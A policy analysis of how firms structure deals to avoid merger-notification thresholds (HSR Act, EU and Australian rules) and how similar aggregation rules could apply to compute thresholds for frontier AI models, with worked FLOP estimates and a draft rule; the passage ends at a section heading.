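If companies ignored the threshold, the number of deals would change gradually with price rather than drop suddenly at the threshold. In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023) examined acquisitions by US firms from 2001 to 2019 and found about 40 percent more deals than expected just below the threshold.

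Chance and round numbers are unlikely explanations for the cluster. From 2001 to 2004 the threshold was exactly $50 million, so a preference for round prices could have produced one. But since 2005 the threshold has moved with national income, to figures such as $84.4 million in 2018, and Kepler, Naiker and Stewart explain in a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog that the cluster moved with it each year. They also found no cluster in two sets of deals in which companies had nothing to gain from a lower price: hotel and real estate deals, which are exempt at any price, and deals priced around the following year's threshold.

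The deals just below the threshold also tended to have the terms one would expect if companies were adjusting prices to stay under it. They more often involved a public company buying a private one, with an earnout and a job for the target's chief executive, and the buyers paid lower premiums. The two companies were also more likely to be direct competitors. A master's thesis summarised by Financial Forum repeated the test on nearly 10,000 American deals from 2004 to 2023 and also found a cluster. Deals paid entirely in cash were more than twice as likely as others to fall just below the threshold.

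Buyers can produce a cluster of deals just below the threshold without adjusting prices. They might choose smaller targets, or give up on larger deals because they fear a challenge. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* (Aggarwal and Baxamusa, 2025) helps distinguish these explanations from price adjustment because it covers deals in which one publicly traded company bought another. A public target has a market price and its shareholders vote on the sale, so a buyer can't easily pay part of the price as a founder's salary. But the buyer can still choose a smaller target or abandon a larger one. If those choices were the main causes of the cluster, public deals would cluster too.

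Aggarwal and Baxamusa found no significant clustering of deals just below the notification threshold. They estimated the density of deals separately on each side and tested whether the two estimates met at the threshold. There were 104 deals in the $10 million below it and 97 in the $10 million above it. Mergers between direct competitors, which have the most to gain from escaping review, did not cluster either, but deals for private targets did.

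This is good evidence that buyers of private companies adjust the price, although 201 public deals is a small sample. A 40 percent excess across the whole $10 million below the threshold would probably have shown up in it, but a cluster confined to the last $1 million or $2 million might not have.

These tests also leave out every deal without a published value. Wollmann found that about 60 percent of more than 123,000 American mergers between 1994 and 2011 had none. Such deals became much more common relative to the rest after Congress raised the threshold in 2001, which suggests that many companies withheld the value on purpose. Companies whose deals fall below the threshold have the most reason to do so, because announcing the price may alert the agencies to a deal they would otherwise miss. The published figures may therefore understate the cluster.

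Because public deals don't cluster just below the threshold, Aggarwal and Baxamusa could compare mergers on either side of it with little concern that companies had chosen which side to be on. Their sample included 483 mergers up to $50 million below the threshold and 469 up to $50 million above. After the mergers below the threshold, research spending fell by about 14 percent relative to the others, and comparing only mergers within $10 million of the threshold gave a similar estimate. Share prices of competing firms also rose more when companies announced mergers below the threshold, as one would expect if competition was about to weaken.

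Buyers in the unreported mergers closed 53 percent of their targets' sites within three years, compared with 32 percent in the reported ones. The gap shrinks to about six percentage points once the economists control for other differences between the deals. They acknowledge that some of the lost research may have been wasteful.

### Buying in stages

A buyer could try to stay below the HSR threshold by splitting one large purchase into several small ones. The main countermeasure is to add what the buyer already holds to what it is about to buy. The reason, according to an FTC guide that Aggarwal and Baxamusa cite, is that the agencies want to examine the effect of combining two businesses, however many purchases it takes.

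Suppose company A buys 20 percent of company B, whose shares are worth $400 million in total. A pays $80 million, which is below the $133.9 million threshold, and files nothing. Six months later, A wants to buy another 15 percent for $60 million. That purchase is also below the threshold, but A would then hold shares worth $140 million. If the companies also meet the company-size test, both must file, and A must wait before completing the second purchase.

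The HSR rules value the earlier shares at their current price. If B's shares had fallen by a tenth, A's first stake would be worth $72 million and the second would cost $54 million. The total would be $126 million, and A could buy the second stake without filing.

Buying in stages is lawful if the buyer stays below the threshold until the agencies have had a chance to review the deal. HSF Kramer describes deals with two closings, in which the buyer acquires a first block of shares below the threshold, files, and pays for the rest only after the agencies have cleared the purchase.

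The rules differ for assets such as factories or patents. The HSR rules generally add together asset purchases from the same seller if they take place within 180 days. The EU Merger Regulation treats two or more deals between the same buyer and seller within two years as a single merger, dated to the last deal. For example, a seller might divide a business with €400 million of EU turnover into two equal parts, each below the €250 million threshold in the Regulation's main test. If the same buyer takes both within two years, their turnover counts together, and the buyer must notify the whole purchase, including the part it already owns.

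Neither system adds up purchases from unrelated sellers. A company could buy a dozen veterinary clinics from a dozen owners for $20 million each, or $240 million in total, without ever reaching the HSR threshold. Private equity firms, which pool investors' money to buy companies, often use this strategy to buy one business and then add its competitors. *Are Private Equity Funds Liable for Anticompetitive Acquisitions?* (Asil, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that private equity acquisitions grew tenfold in two decades and shifted toward consolidating industries. Many purchases of competitors escaped early detection because they were below the reporting thresholds.

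Australia's compulsory notification system, which began on 1 January 2026, counts certain acquisitions from the previous three years toward its thresholds, even if the sellers were unrelated. The earlier targets must have supplied the same or competing products. Ordinarily, a company must notify if the merging businesses have at least A$200 million in combined Australian turnover and the target has at least A$50 million. For example, a group with A$300 million in turnover might buy three competing clinic chains over two years, each with A$20 million. The first two purchases bring the targets' total to A$40 million, and the third brings it to A$60 million, so the group must notify the third. For buyers with at least A$500 million in turnover, the target threshold falls from A$50 million to A$10 million.

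### Parked shares and early dividends

Adding a buyer's holdings together doesn't help if someone else holds shares for the buyer. In the 1980s, some investors secretly building stakes in public companies bought shares up to the HSR threshold, then $15 million, and had an investment bank buy more. After an agreed period, the investor could demand the bank's shares, or the bank could require the investor to take them. The investors mainly wanted to hide their purchases from the target, because a buyer of shares on the market has to tell the target when it files. According to HSF Kramer, the Justice Department sued several of these investors in 1988, including Donald Trump, and all of them settled.

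The agencies relied on Rule 801.90, *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). Under this rule, if companies use a transaction or device to avoid their HSR duties, the agencies disregard it and apply the Act to "the substance of the transaction".

Canon's purchase of Toshiba's medical business shows how a buyer can pay before filing a merger notification. Toshiba was in financial trouble and needed the money before its financial year ended on 31 March 2016, which left no time for a waiting period. It sold all the voting shares in the business to a new company for $900. Canon paid about $6 billion for one share without voting rights and for options to buy the ordinary shares later. On paper, neither purchase required a filing. Canon then filed, waited for clearance, and used its options in December.

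The agencies argued that Canon had bought the business in March. Toshiba already had its money, and the new company stood to gain or lose almost nothing from how the business performed. If the review had found the deal illegal, the agencies could not have kept the business with Toshiba, because Toshiba had already sold it. Both companies settled in 2019.

Toshiba did need the cash, but the FTC said that didn't matter, because Toshiba got it early only by skipping the waiting period. The FTC contrasted this with a structure that saves tax for reasons unrelated to filing, which is not an avoidance device even if it also avoids a filing.

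Under this rule, the agencies must show that the companies chose the deal's structure to avoid or delay a filing, and that the deal is reportable once that structure is disregarded. A deal priced at $133 million doesn't violate the rule, because it has no such structure to disregard.

Dividends are harder to classify. For deals between the two HSR value thresholds, the size of the target matters as well as the price. Suppose a software company has $40 million in assets, half of it cash. If it pays the $20 million to its shareholders before the sale, its assets fall below the required $26.8 million and neither side has to file. The shareholders lose nothing, because the dividend makes up for the lower sale price.

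In 2003 FTC staff advised that such a dividend could never be an avoidance device. They later withdrew that advice and now ask whether the parties would have chosen the same structure without a duty to file. An owner who wants to take out spare cash before selling a company can credibly say yes. The FTC said it would look more closely at payouts that involve more than the cash on hand.

### Funds that the rules treat as separate buyers

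A large company could also spread a purchase over its subsidiaries. The HSR rules prevent this by attributing each purchase to the buyer's ultimate parent, the person or company at the top of the chain of control. One company controls another if it holds at least half of the voting shares or can appoint at least half of the board. For a partnership or limited liability company, control means a right to at least half the profits, or to at least half the assets if the business dissolves.

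This rule works well for an ordinary corporation, where the parent both owns and manages its subsidiaries. In private equity, one firm manages several funds, but pension funds and other outside investors own nearly all of each fund, usually in small shares. Since no investor owns half, each fund counts as its own ultimate parent. *Misaligned Measures of Control* (Asil, Barrios and Wollmann, 2023) examines the consequences.

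Suppose a private equity firm buys a corporation for $200 million through four funds, the largest of which takes 45 percent, or $90 million. When the filing threshold was $101 million, none of the funds would have had to file. The effective threshold for such a deal is the official one divided by the largest fund's share. At 45 percent, today's threshold of $133.9 million becomes about $298 million.

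If the target is a limited liability company, a firm can avoid reporting a purchase at any price by splitting it among four funds. A buyer has to report buying an interest in such a company only if it gains control, and none of the four funds does. The firm can then buy the target's main competitor in the same way.

Asil, Barrios and Wollmann also looked for the effect in data from 2003 to 2019. The agencies don't publish every filing, so the economists counted deals where the agencies publicly ended the waiting period early, as they did for most reported deals. For deals between about $100 million and $500 million, the filing rate was more than 25 percentage points lower for buyers backed by private equity than for other buyers.

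A second test measured the time between announcing a deal and completing it. For public buyers, the typical delay rose as soon as the price crossed the threshold, but for private equity firms it stayed at zero until the price reached the higher threshold. The private equity firms may have had good tax or financial reasons for using several funds, so the missing filings don't prove that they set out to avoid review.

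In 2011 the FTC began requiring funds that file a merger notification to disclose overlapping businesses held by other funds under the same manager. This "associates rule" gives officials more information about reported deals, but it doesn't change which deals companies must report. That would change only if the HSR rules defined control by management as well as ownership.

Rule 801.90 is not much help with private equity. In a 1987 case, Beazer, a British construction company, wanted to buy the American company Koppers. It bought shares just under the threshold and formed a partnership with two financial institutions to buy more. No partner held half, so the partnership had no parent, much like a private equity fund. The agencies sued because Beazer had arranged in advance to buy out its partners, and Beazer settled. By contrast, a private equity firm that uses several funds to reduce tax,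 and keeps using them after the deal, can give a reason for the structure that has nothing to do with filing.

### Licensing the technology and hiring the staff

In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, including two of its founders. It also paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to use Inflection's models. Inflection remained a separate company, and Microsoft bought none of its shares. Lawyers call such a deal an "acquihire".

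Neither the non-exclusive licence nor the hiring requires an HSR filing, whatever the deal's price. HSF Kramer explains that the FTC has long treated an exclusive licence as an asset a company can acquire, but not a non-exclusive licence, which leaves the owner free to license the same technology to others. Hiring people is not an acquisition either. Yet a start-up whose engineers have left may have little chance of competing, even if it still owns its technology.

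In December 2025, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, made a much larger deal with Groq, which designs chips for running finished AI models. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired its chief executive and core engineers. HSF Kramer puts the price at $20 billion, while Kitson (2026), in *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation*, puts it at $17 billion. Nvidia did not file an HSR notification, although either figure is more than thirty times the upper HSR threshold.

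In September 2026 the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had tried to avoid antitrust scrutiny in its licensing deal with Groq, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). 许's *规避反垄断审查？* ("Evading antitrust review?"), a Chinese account of the same story, adds that officials had reached no conclusion, and that they could seek a fine but probably wouldn't try to undo the deal.

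The FTC's top antitrust official had already said in March that these deals appear designed solely to avoid merger reporting (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). If officials can prove that, they have established the purpose that Rule 801.90 requires, but they would still have to show that the deal was in substance a reportable acquisition.

HSF Kramer thinks that would usually fail. In the earlier cases, someone held shares on the buyer's behalf, the buyer paid in full before filing, or ownership later changed hands again. None of that happened with Groq, which still runs a cloud service and can license its chips to others. HSF Kramer is a law firm that advises companies, but its reading fits the two-part test the FTC has described. The agencies would have a better case if the start-up closed down after the deal, since a licence that nobody else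 can obtain is exclusive in practice.

Other countries have looked at what the buyer ends up with. In 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Inflection's team and know-how together amounted to a business, so it could examine Microsoft's deal as a merger, which it then cleared. Germany's authority also considered the deal a merger but could not review it, because Inflection did too little business in Germany to meet the local activity test.

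The FTC could similarly treat a licence as an acquisition when the buyer also hires a large part of the licensor's technical staff. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said in January 2026 that the agency might need to issue more guidance on these deals, according to Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026). He raised them again in March while asking for public comment on the HSR rules (Fortes, *US FTC seeks input on HSR rule post-vacatur; chair flags acqui-hires*, 2026). A threshold set at a fixed percentage of staff would be easy to apply, but companies would probably keep their hiring just below it.

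### Fixed rules and proof of purpose

Parent attribution, the adding of earlier holdings and the EU's two-year rule are mechanical. A company can apply them from its own records, and an authority that finds a breach doesn't have to prove why the company structured the deal as it did. Australia's rule is nearly as simple, except that someone has to decide which products compete. But companies can plan around mechanical rules by waiting two years and a day or holding 49 percent of a partnership.

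Rule 801.90 can apply to deal structures that nobody foresaw, but it depends on evidence of what the companies intended. HSF Kramer describes its enforcement as sporadic, and the FTC called the Canon case the first of its kind in a number of years. FTC staff decline to tell companies in advance whether the rule applies to a particular deal, because the answer depends on facts that only the companies know.

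The anti-avoidance rule is most useful when a company exploits a mechanical rule and plans to reverse the arrangement later. HSF Kramer gives the example of a new venture in which two companies each hold 49 percent and an unrelated investor holds the other 2 percent. The venture has no parent and no balance sheet, so it can make a mid-sized acquisition without filing. The companies have broken no rule if the investor really keeps the 2 percent, but if they have agreed to take it over after the purchase, the agencies have grounds to treat the venture as a device for avoidance.

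## Counting the compute of a model trained in parts

Under the HSR Act, a buyer adds the shares it already holds to those it is about to buy, so it can't avoid a filing just by splitting up a purchase. A compute threshold needs an aggregation rule too, because developers build models in stages. A developer may pre-train a model one year and fine-tune it the next, use a second model to write the training data, or start from a model that another company has published. Whether the total exceeds 10^26 FLOP depends on which stages and which companies' compute are included under the law.

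### Two ways to estimate training compute

Suppose a developer trains a language model on 50,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip has a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about right for Nvidia's H100 working with 16-bit numbers. Chips often have to wait for data or for one another, so assume the developer gets 40 percent of that speed. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the hardware estimate is:

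50,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP

The second method uses the model's design instead. Suppose the model has one trillion parameters and trains on 26 trillion tokens. Of the six operations per parameter per token, two make a prediction and four work out how to correct the parameters afterwards. The estimate is:

6 × 10^12 × 2.6 × 10^13 = 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP

Real estimates rarely match this well. Across 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, according to *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's scientific service.

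The hardware estimate depends heavily on utilisation, the share of their top speed that the chips achieve, which is typically between 20 and 60 percent. The run above would come to 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP at 20 percent, below the American threshold, and 2.3 × 10^26 at 60 percent. A developer who has to report before training can only predict utilisation. The method also can't separate two programs that share a chip, and it misses work done on another company's computers.

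The parameter estimate avoids those problems but requires design details that developers often keep secret. It can also greatly overstate the compute of a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. If the trillion-parameter model used 100 billion parameters for each token, the correct total would be 1.56 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the first estimate. The formula also leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text, but the omission is usually minor. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25.

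Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the average. Their main text uses the geometric mean and their annex the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the estimates differ. For estimates of 8.4 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26, the geometric mean is just above 10^26 and the harmonic mean just below it, so a law would have to specify which mean to use.

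The EU lets providers choose their method. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), an estimate is acceptable if the provider believes it is accurate to within 30 percent. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A provider could estimate 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith and use 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. Providers whose first estimate is below the threshold must therefore keep monitoring the total during training and afterwards.

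### Counting by default

Developers invent new techniques faster than legislators can amend a law that lists which ones count toward the total. Erben and colleagues therefore propose counting every technique, including new ones, unless it meets the conditions for exclusion.

In doubtful cases, they suggest counting a computation if it either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state.

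AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It searched through possible continuations to choose each move, and then trained on the results. For each move, the search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and the training about 10^11. A rule that counted only the updates to the parameters would have missed more than 99 percent of the compute. The games were also useful mainly to the version of the program that played them, so it makes sense to count them as part of its training.

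The American definitions are much shorter. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) counts the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" that the developer later makes to an existing model. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California's SB 53 has nearly the same list. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does too.

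| Compute used for | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | US texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer | Counts | Counts, but developers need not track small stages in detail | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts unless the data is public | Does not count if other models could reuse the data | No mention |
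| Training the larger model used in distillation | Does not count | Does not count | No mention; New York repealed its rule |
| Training models that the developer later merges | Counts | Usually counts, with shared work counted once | No mention |
| Abandoned runs and failed experiments | Does not count | Does not count | No mention |

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, replaces "material modifications" with "substantial modification". Elsewhere, the bill defines that term as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its parameters or adding a feature. Such changes may need no training. A second round of pre-training, however, might not count, because it is neither fine-tuning nor a change in deployment. Congress could fix this by writing "any further training" instead.

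### Small stages near the threshold

Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together use less than 20 percent of the total compute, unless the regulator asks for it. They chose that figure because the two estimation methods still leave an error of almost that size after averaging.

This would save work on models far above or below the threshold, but it could change the result for a model close to it. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The second stage is only 14 percent of the total, but leaving it out would put the model below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

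Later stages are also growing. Erben and colleagues put them at about 20 percent of the total compute for R1, a reasoning model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. That is a larger share than Heim and Koessler had found for any large model in 2024. Even a very small stage can greatly improve a particular skill. In one experiment they cite, fine-tuning with about 2 percent of the original compute raised a small model's score on school mathematics problems from 45 to 68 percent.

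A better rule would require developers to include every stage but let them give rough figures for small ones. A rough figure takes little effort, and the estimate for pre-training is imprecise anyway.

### Synthetic data and distillation

The definitions differ most on synthetic data and distillation. Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, often with text that the larger model has written.

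Suppose the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example generates 10 trillion tokens, and the developer uses them to train a model with 100 billion parameters. Training the smaller model takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating those tokens takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times as much. Training the larger model took 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP.

The American definitions would probably count only the 6 × 10^24, far below their threshold. If the text isn't public, the European Commission would also count the compute used to generate it, including the compute for any text the developer discarded. The total would then be 2.6 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. If a law also counted the larger model's training, the total would be about 1.8 × 10^26, above the American threshold too.

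The Commission leaves out the compute used to generate public data because that data may be impossible to tell from other public text. This is a good reason to exempt a developer who collects such text from the internet, but not the developer who generated it and knows how much compute it took. In the example, publishing the 10 trillion tokens would bring the smaller model back below the EU threshold without changing the model. The exemption should cover only data that someone else made public.

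Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that other models could reuse, because they want to treat a developer who generates data the same as one who buys it. They acknowledge that the AI Act's explanatory text lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. They make an exception for distillation in which a smaller model learns from the probabilities that a larger one assigns to each possible next token. They would count the compute used to produce those probabilities but not the compute used to train the larger model. They still list distillation among the unsolved problems.

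New York's RAISE Act originally went further. It covered a smaller model distilled from a frontier model or its output if the smaller model's compute cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. At the 2024 prices estimated by Heim and Koessler, $5 million bought about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, a fourteenth of the main threshold. An amendment signed in March 2026 removed the distillation rule, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

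Counting all the compute used to train the larger model would be excessive. One large model can be used to train dozens of small ones, and each would then exceed the threshold, even one small enough to run on a phone. The compute used to generate the data should count, however, because the developer uses it to train a particular model and usually knows roughly how much it is.

### Merged models and abandoned runs

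Developers can merge models by averaging their parameters. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, makes two copies, and trains one further on programming and the other on biology, using 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for each. Each copy's total is then 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer merges the copies, Erben and colleagues would count the shared pre-training once and add the further training of both copies, which gives 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Adding the two copies' totals would count the pre-training twice and give 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

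They treat a mixture of experts built from several existing models differently. For ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each, they would use the figure for the largest, 10^25, instead of the sum, 10^26, reasoning that such a combination mostly draws on abilities the models already had. But they acknowledge that this could leave a great deal of compute uncounted, and that regulators might have to switch to the sum. The European Commission counts the training compute behind all the parameters in the combined model, which is the safer choice when the only consequence is having to file a report.

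Neither approach applies to a service that sends each question to one of several separate models. No single model contains all the training, so each model's training compute is counted separately.

Abandoned runs also don't count toward the total. The Commission excludes experiments that improve a model only through what people learn from them. This leaves out a lot of compute but makes sense for a rule about models, because none of that compute went into training the finished parameters. If a developer later returns to an abandoned model and trains it further, the earlier work should then count.

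### When another company modifies the model

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run. Anything the provider does to the model afterwards counts as work on the same model, so the provider can't restart the compute count by renaming an updated version.

If another company modifies the model, it becomes the provider of the modified version if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified version is presumed to be one too, and the new provider must notify the Commission.

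For the model in the worked example, a third of the original training compute is 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission chose a proportion because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed figure would treat the same work on large and small models differently. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original total, the limit for a systemic-risk model is a third of the EU threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the original developer had disclosed its total, the same modifier could use almost sixteen times as much compute before becoming a provider.

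California legislators tried a fixed figure in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model, according to a California Assembly analysis. A fixed figure is easier to apply than the EU's limit, which rises with the size of the original model. For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, the EU's limit would be 3.3 × 10^26, more than three times the American threshold for a new model.

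Suppose an outside company modifies the model in the example four times, using 4 × 10^25 FLOP each time. No single modification reaches a third of the original training compute, but together they use 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than the original training. The guidelines don't specify whether to add them together. The Commission could treat the series as one modification, since the one-third threshold is only a guide and the broader test is whether the model has changed significantly, but a company can't be sure of this from the guidelines.

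The term "the original model" is also unclear after the first modification. If it means the latest version, the limit rises with each modification. A company could increase the total compute by nearly a third three times in a row, bringing it to almost 2.4 times the original amount. The limit should therefore stay tied to the model the company started with.

### Work divided among companies

Whether two companies have shared one training run or carried out two depends on the legal definition. The European Commission includes work done "on behalf of the provider" in the count, so hiring a contractor doesn't start a new one. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, the Commission may look at who controls the parameters to decide whether the customer or the developer modified it.

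The guidelines are less clear about affiliates. A subsidiary that trains a model on its parent's instructions is acting on the parent's behalf, but two sister companies may each claim to be working for themselves. The American texts mention affiliates only when adding up money. New York and Illinois count affiliates' revenue, and the FRONTIER Act counts their revenue and AI spending. None of these provisions expressly adds affiliates' compute, so a group could be large enough for the strictest duties even though no company in it counts as a frontier developer.

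New York's definition leaves a similar gap when unrelated companies train the same model. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Suppose one company pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes it, and another trains it further with the same amount. The finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, but neither company has used enough to qualify.

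Two other phrases in the New York State Senate's text could change that result. The list of what counts includes the original training run, without specifying who carried it out. A "person" can also be a "group of persons acting in concert", so two companies that planned the work together might count as one developer. Neither phrase clearly covers a company that only downloads a published model.

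Under a draft amendment in the Illinois General Assembly, an unaffiliated company that modifies a frontier model could become its frontier developer, and the original developer would not be responsible for the modified model. The text the Senate later passed does not include that wording.

Training one model across several sites makes it easier to divide the work among companies or countries. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that governments still rely on developers' own figures. With a clear definition, honest companies would at least know what to add up.

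### A draft aggregation rule

These gaps resemble the ones that merger authorities closed by adding up staged purchases and attributing a subsidiary's purchases to its parent. A rule for training could combine both ideas:

1. A developer must report a model if its total compute exceeds, or will exceed, 10^26 FLOP.
2. The total includes all training, over the 36 months before the latest stage ends, of the model and of any earlier model whose parameters it contains. It also includes the cost of generating their training data, except data that an outsider made public. Shared work counts once.
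3. The developer adds together its own work, that of companies under the same control, and that of anyone working for them or by agreement with them. Control includes the power to decide how to train the model or who may use its parameters.
4. A developer that starts from an outsider's model counts only its own work at first. It adds the outsider's compute once its own modifications over the 36 months exceed a third of that compute. If it cannot find out or estimate the figure, it assumes 10^26 FLOP.

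The company that made four modifications would have to report when it planned the second, because that would bring its own work to 8 × 10^25 FLOP, above the limit of 5.2 × 10^25. A parent company that pre-trained a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and left 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning to a subsidiary would also have to report. The company that doubled the compute of a published model would have to report too, even if it had never spoken to the original developer.

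The definition of control is broader than the HSR Act's, which lets private equity funds under one manager count as separate buyers. A test like the HSR Act's could miss cases where one company directs the training at an AI laboratory that has many investors.

Thirty-six months is also the period that the FRONTIER Act uses for revenue and spending, and that Australia uses for earlier acquisitions. A fixed period means developers don't have to trace a model's history indefinitely, but a company could wait until old work no longer counted. Waiting is much worse for an AI developer than for a buyer of shares. Erben and colleagues report that the compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the largest runs would use 64 to 125 times as much compute after three years, so a model that old would be a poor starting point for a competitive new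 one.

The rule would still miss a model that several unrelated companies modified in turn, each staying below a third. Merger rules likewise don't add together purchases by unrelated buyers. It would be hard to justify making the last company report because of other companies' work. A power to examine individual models below the threshold would suit these cases better.

### Would the rule catch too much?

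One objection to broad counting is that regulators would receive too many reports about harmless work. Once a model has crossed the threshold, every later version is above it too, even if the developer only trained it further to write better Portuguese.

The remedy is to require a new report only when the total has grown by a third since the last one. For the model in the worked example, that means a further 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Thirty-six monthly updates of 10^24 FLOP each would not require a new report, because they add up to only 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

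Small companies would seldom have to report. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, modifying that model enough to trigger a report would cost about $36 million in chip rental. The European Commission expects that few modifications will currently use a third of the original model's training compute. A company also wouldn't have to add together the compute of unrelated models. If it trained twenty small models from scratch with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, each would be counted separately and fall far below the threshold.

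Erben and colleagues advise against exempting training that makes a model safer, because the same techniques can also make it more capable, and regulators would have to judge the purpose of each one. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour is easier to exempt, since it doesn't change the parameters.

Merging models is a harder case because it usually adds less ability than one would expect from their combined compute, so counting all of that compute may discourage a useful technique. This is a serious drawback if crossing the threshold brings audits and security requirements, as it can under the AI Act. It matters much less if the developer only has to file a short report and the regulator can then decide that the merged model needs no further attention.

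## Updating the threshold as deals and models grow

When Congress passed the HSR Act in 1976, it set the threshold at $15 million. The number stayed the same for more than two decades while prices rose, so the Act came to cover deals that Congress would once have considered too small. This is threshold drift, a change in what a fixed threshold covers. A compute threshold drifts much faster, and in two ways. As the largest training runs grow, it covers runs that are no longer among the largest, and as developers learn to get the same abilities from less compute, it misses models as capable as those it once covered.

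### From $15 million to $50 million

Companies reported 1,589 transactions in fiscal year 1992 and 4,926 in fiscal year 2000, according to the FTC and Department of Justice's annual report for 2001. Most of the increase came from a merger boom and little of it from inflation, since consumer prices rose by less than a quarter in those eight years. But inflation had a large effect over the threshold's whole life. Consumer prices tripled between 1976 and 2000, so a business worth $15 million when the Act passed would have sold for about $45 million by 2000 if its value had only kept up with prices.

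An amendment signed in December 2000 raised the threshold to $50 million, effective 1 February 2001, which roughly restored its original purchasing power. It also abolished a rule that could require a filing for buying 15 percent of a company's voting shares, even if the shares cost less than the dollar threshold. But it made the rules stricter for deals above $200 million by removing the test of company size.

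Filings fell by 52 percent, to 2,376 in fiscal year 2001. They would have fallen somewhat even without the new threshold, because the merger market shrank. The total value of reported deals dropped from about $3 trillion to about $1 trillion that year, and exempting small deals can explain only a small part of that drop. Even if all 2,550 missing transactions had been worth the full $50 million, they would have totaled less than $130 billion. But the old threshold still applied for the first four months of the fiscal year, so the figures leave out part of the amendment's effect.

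The agencies issued 70 second requests that year, down 29 percent from 98. Filings fell much more, so the share of deals that received a second request rose from 2.1 to 3.2 percent. This is consistent with small deals having seldom needed a closer look, but the agencies can't issue a second request for a deal that nobody reports, and some of the newly exempt mergers were between direct competitors.

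### Tying the threshold to national income

Congress also tied the threshold to gross national product (GNP), the total income of a country's residents and companies, so it has changed each year since fiscal year 2005 without further votes. In February 2026 it rose 5.9 percent, from $126.4 million to $133.9 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *2026 HSR Merger Notification Thresholds & Fees Announced* (2026). The Act's other size tests follow the same index. Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026) lists them beside their original amounts, and each has grown by the same factor of about 2.7. The thresholds can also fall when GNP does, as they did in 2010 and 2021.

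Because the threshold is indexed, a company planning a deal for next year can predict it to within a few percent. Indexing has also limited the workload over the long run. Companies reported fewer transactions in fiscal year 2025 than in 2001, although the American economy had almost tripled in dollar terms. In between, filings still rose and fell with the merger market, from 716 in fiscal year 2009 to 3,520 in fiscal year 2021.

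The threshold is indexed to GNP, which rises with population and productivity as well as prices. If Congress had chosen consumer prices instead, the threshold would now be around $85 million. Two local hospitals planning a $60 million merger in 2005, when the threshold was $53.1 million, would have had to report it if they met the test of company size. If their value had since kept up with consumer prices, the same merger would be worth about $100 million today and they would not have to report it, even though patients would have no more hospitals to choose from. Indexing to GNP keeps the number of filings manageable partly by letting mergers in small, slow-growing markets fall below the threshold.

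An annual change also lets some companies avoid filing by delaying a deal. The 2026 thresholds applied to deals closing on or after 17 February, so a company that agreed in January to pay $130 million for a competitor could avoid filing by waiting until that date to close. Few deals fall between the old and new thresholds when the adjustment is only 5 or 6 percent.

### Why one index cannot fix a compute threshold

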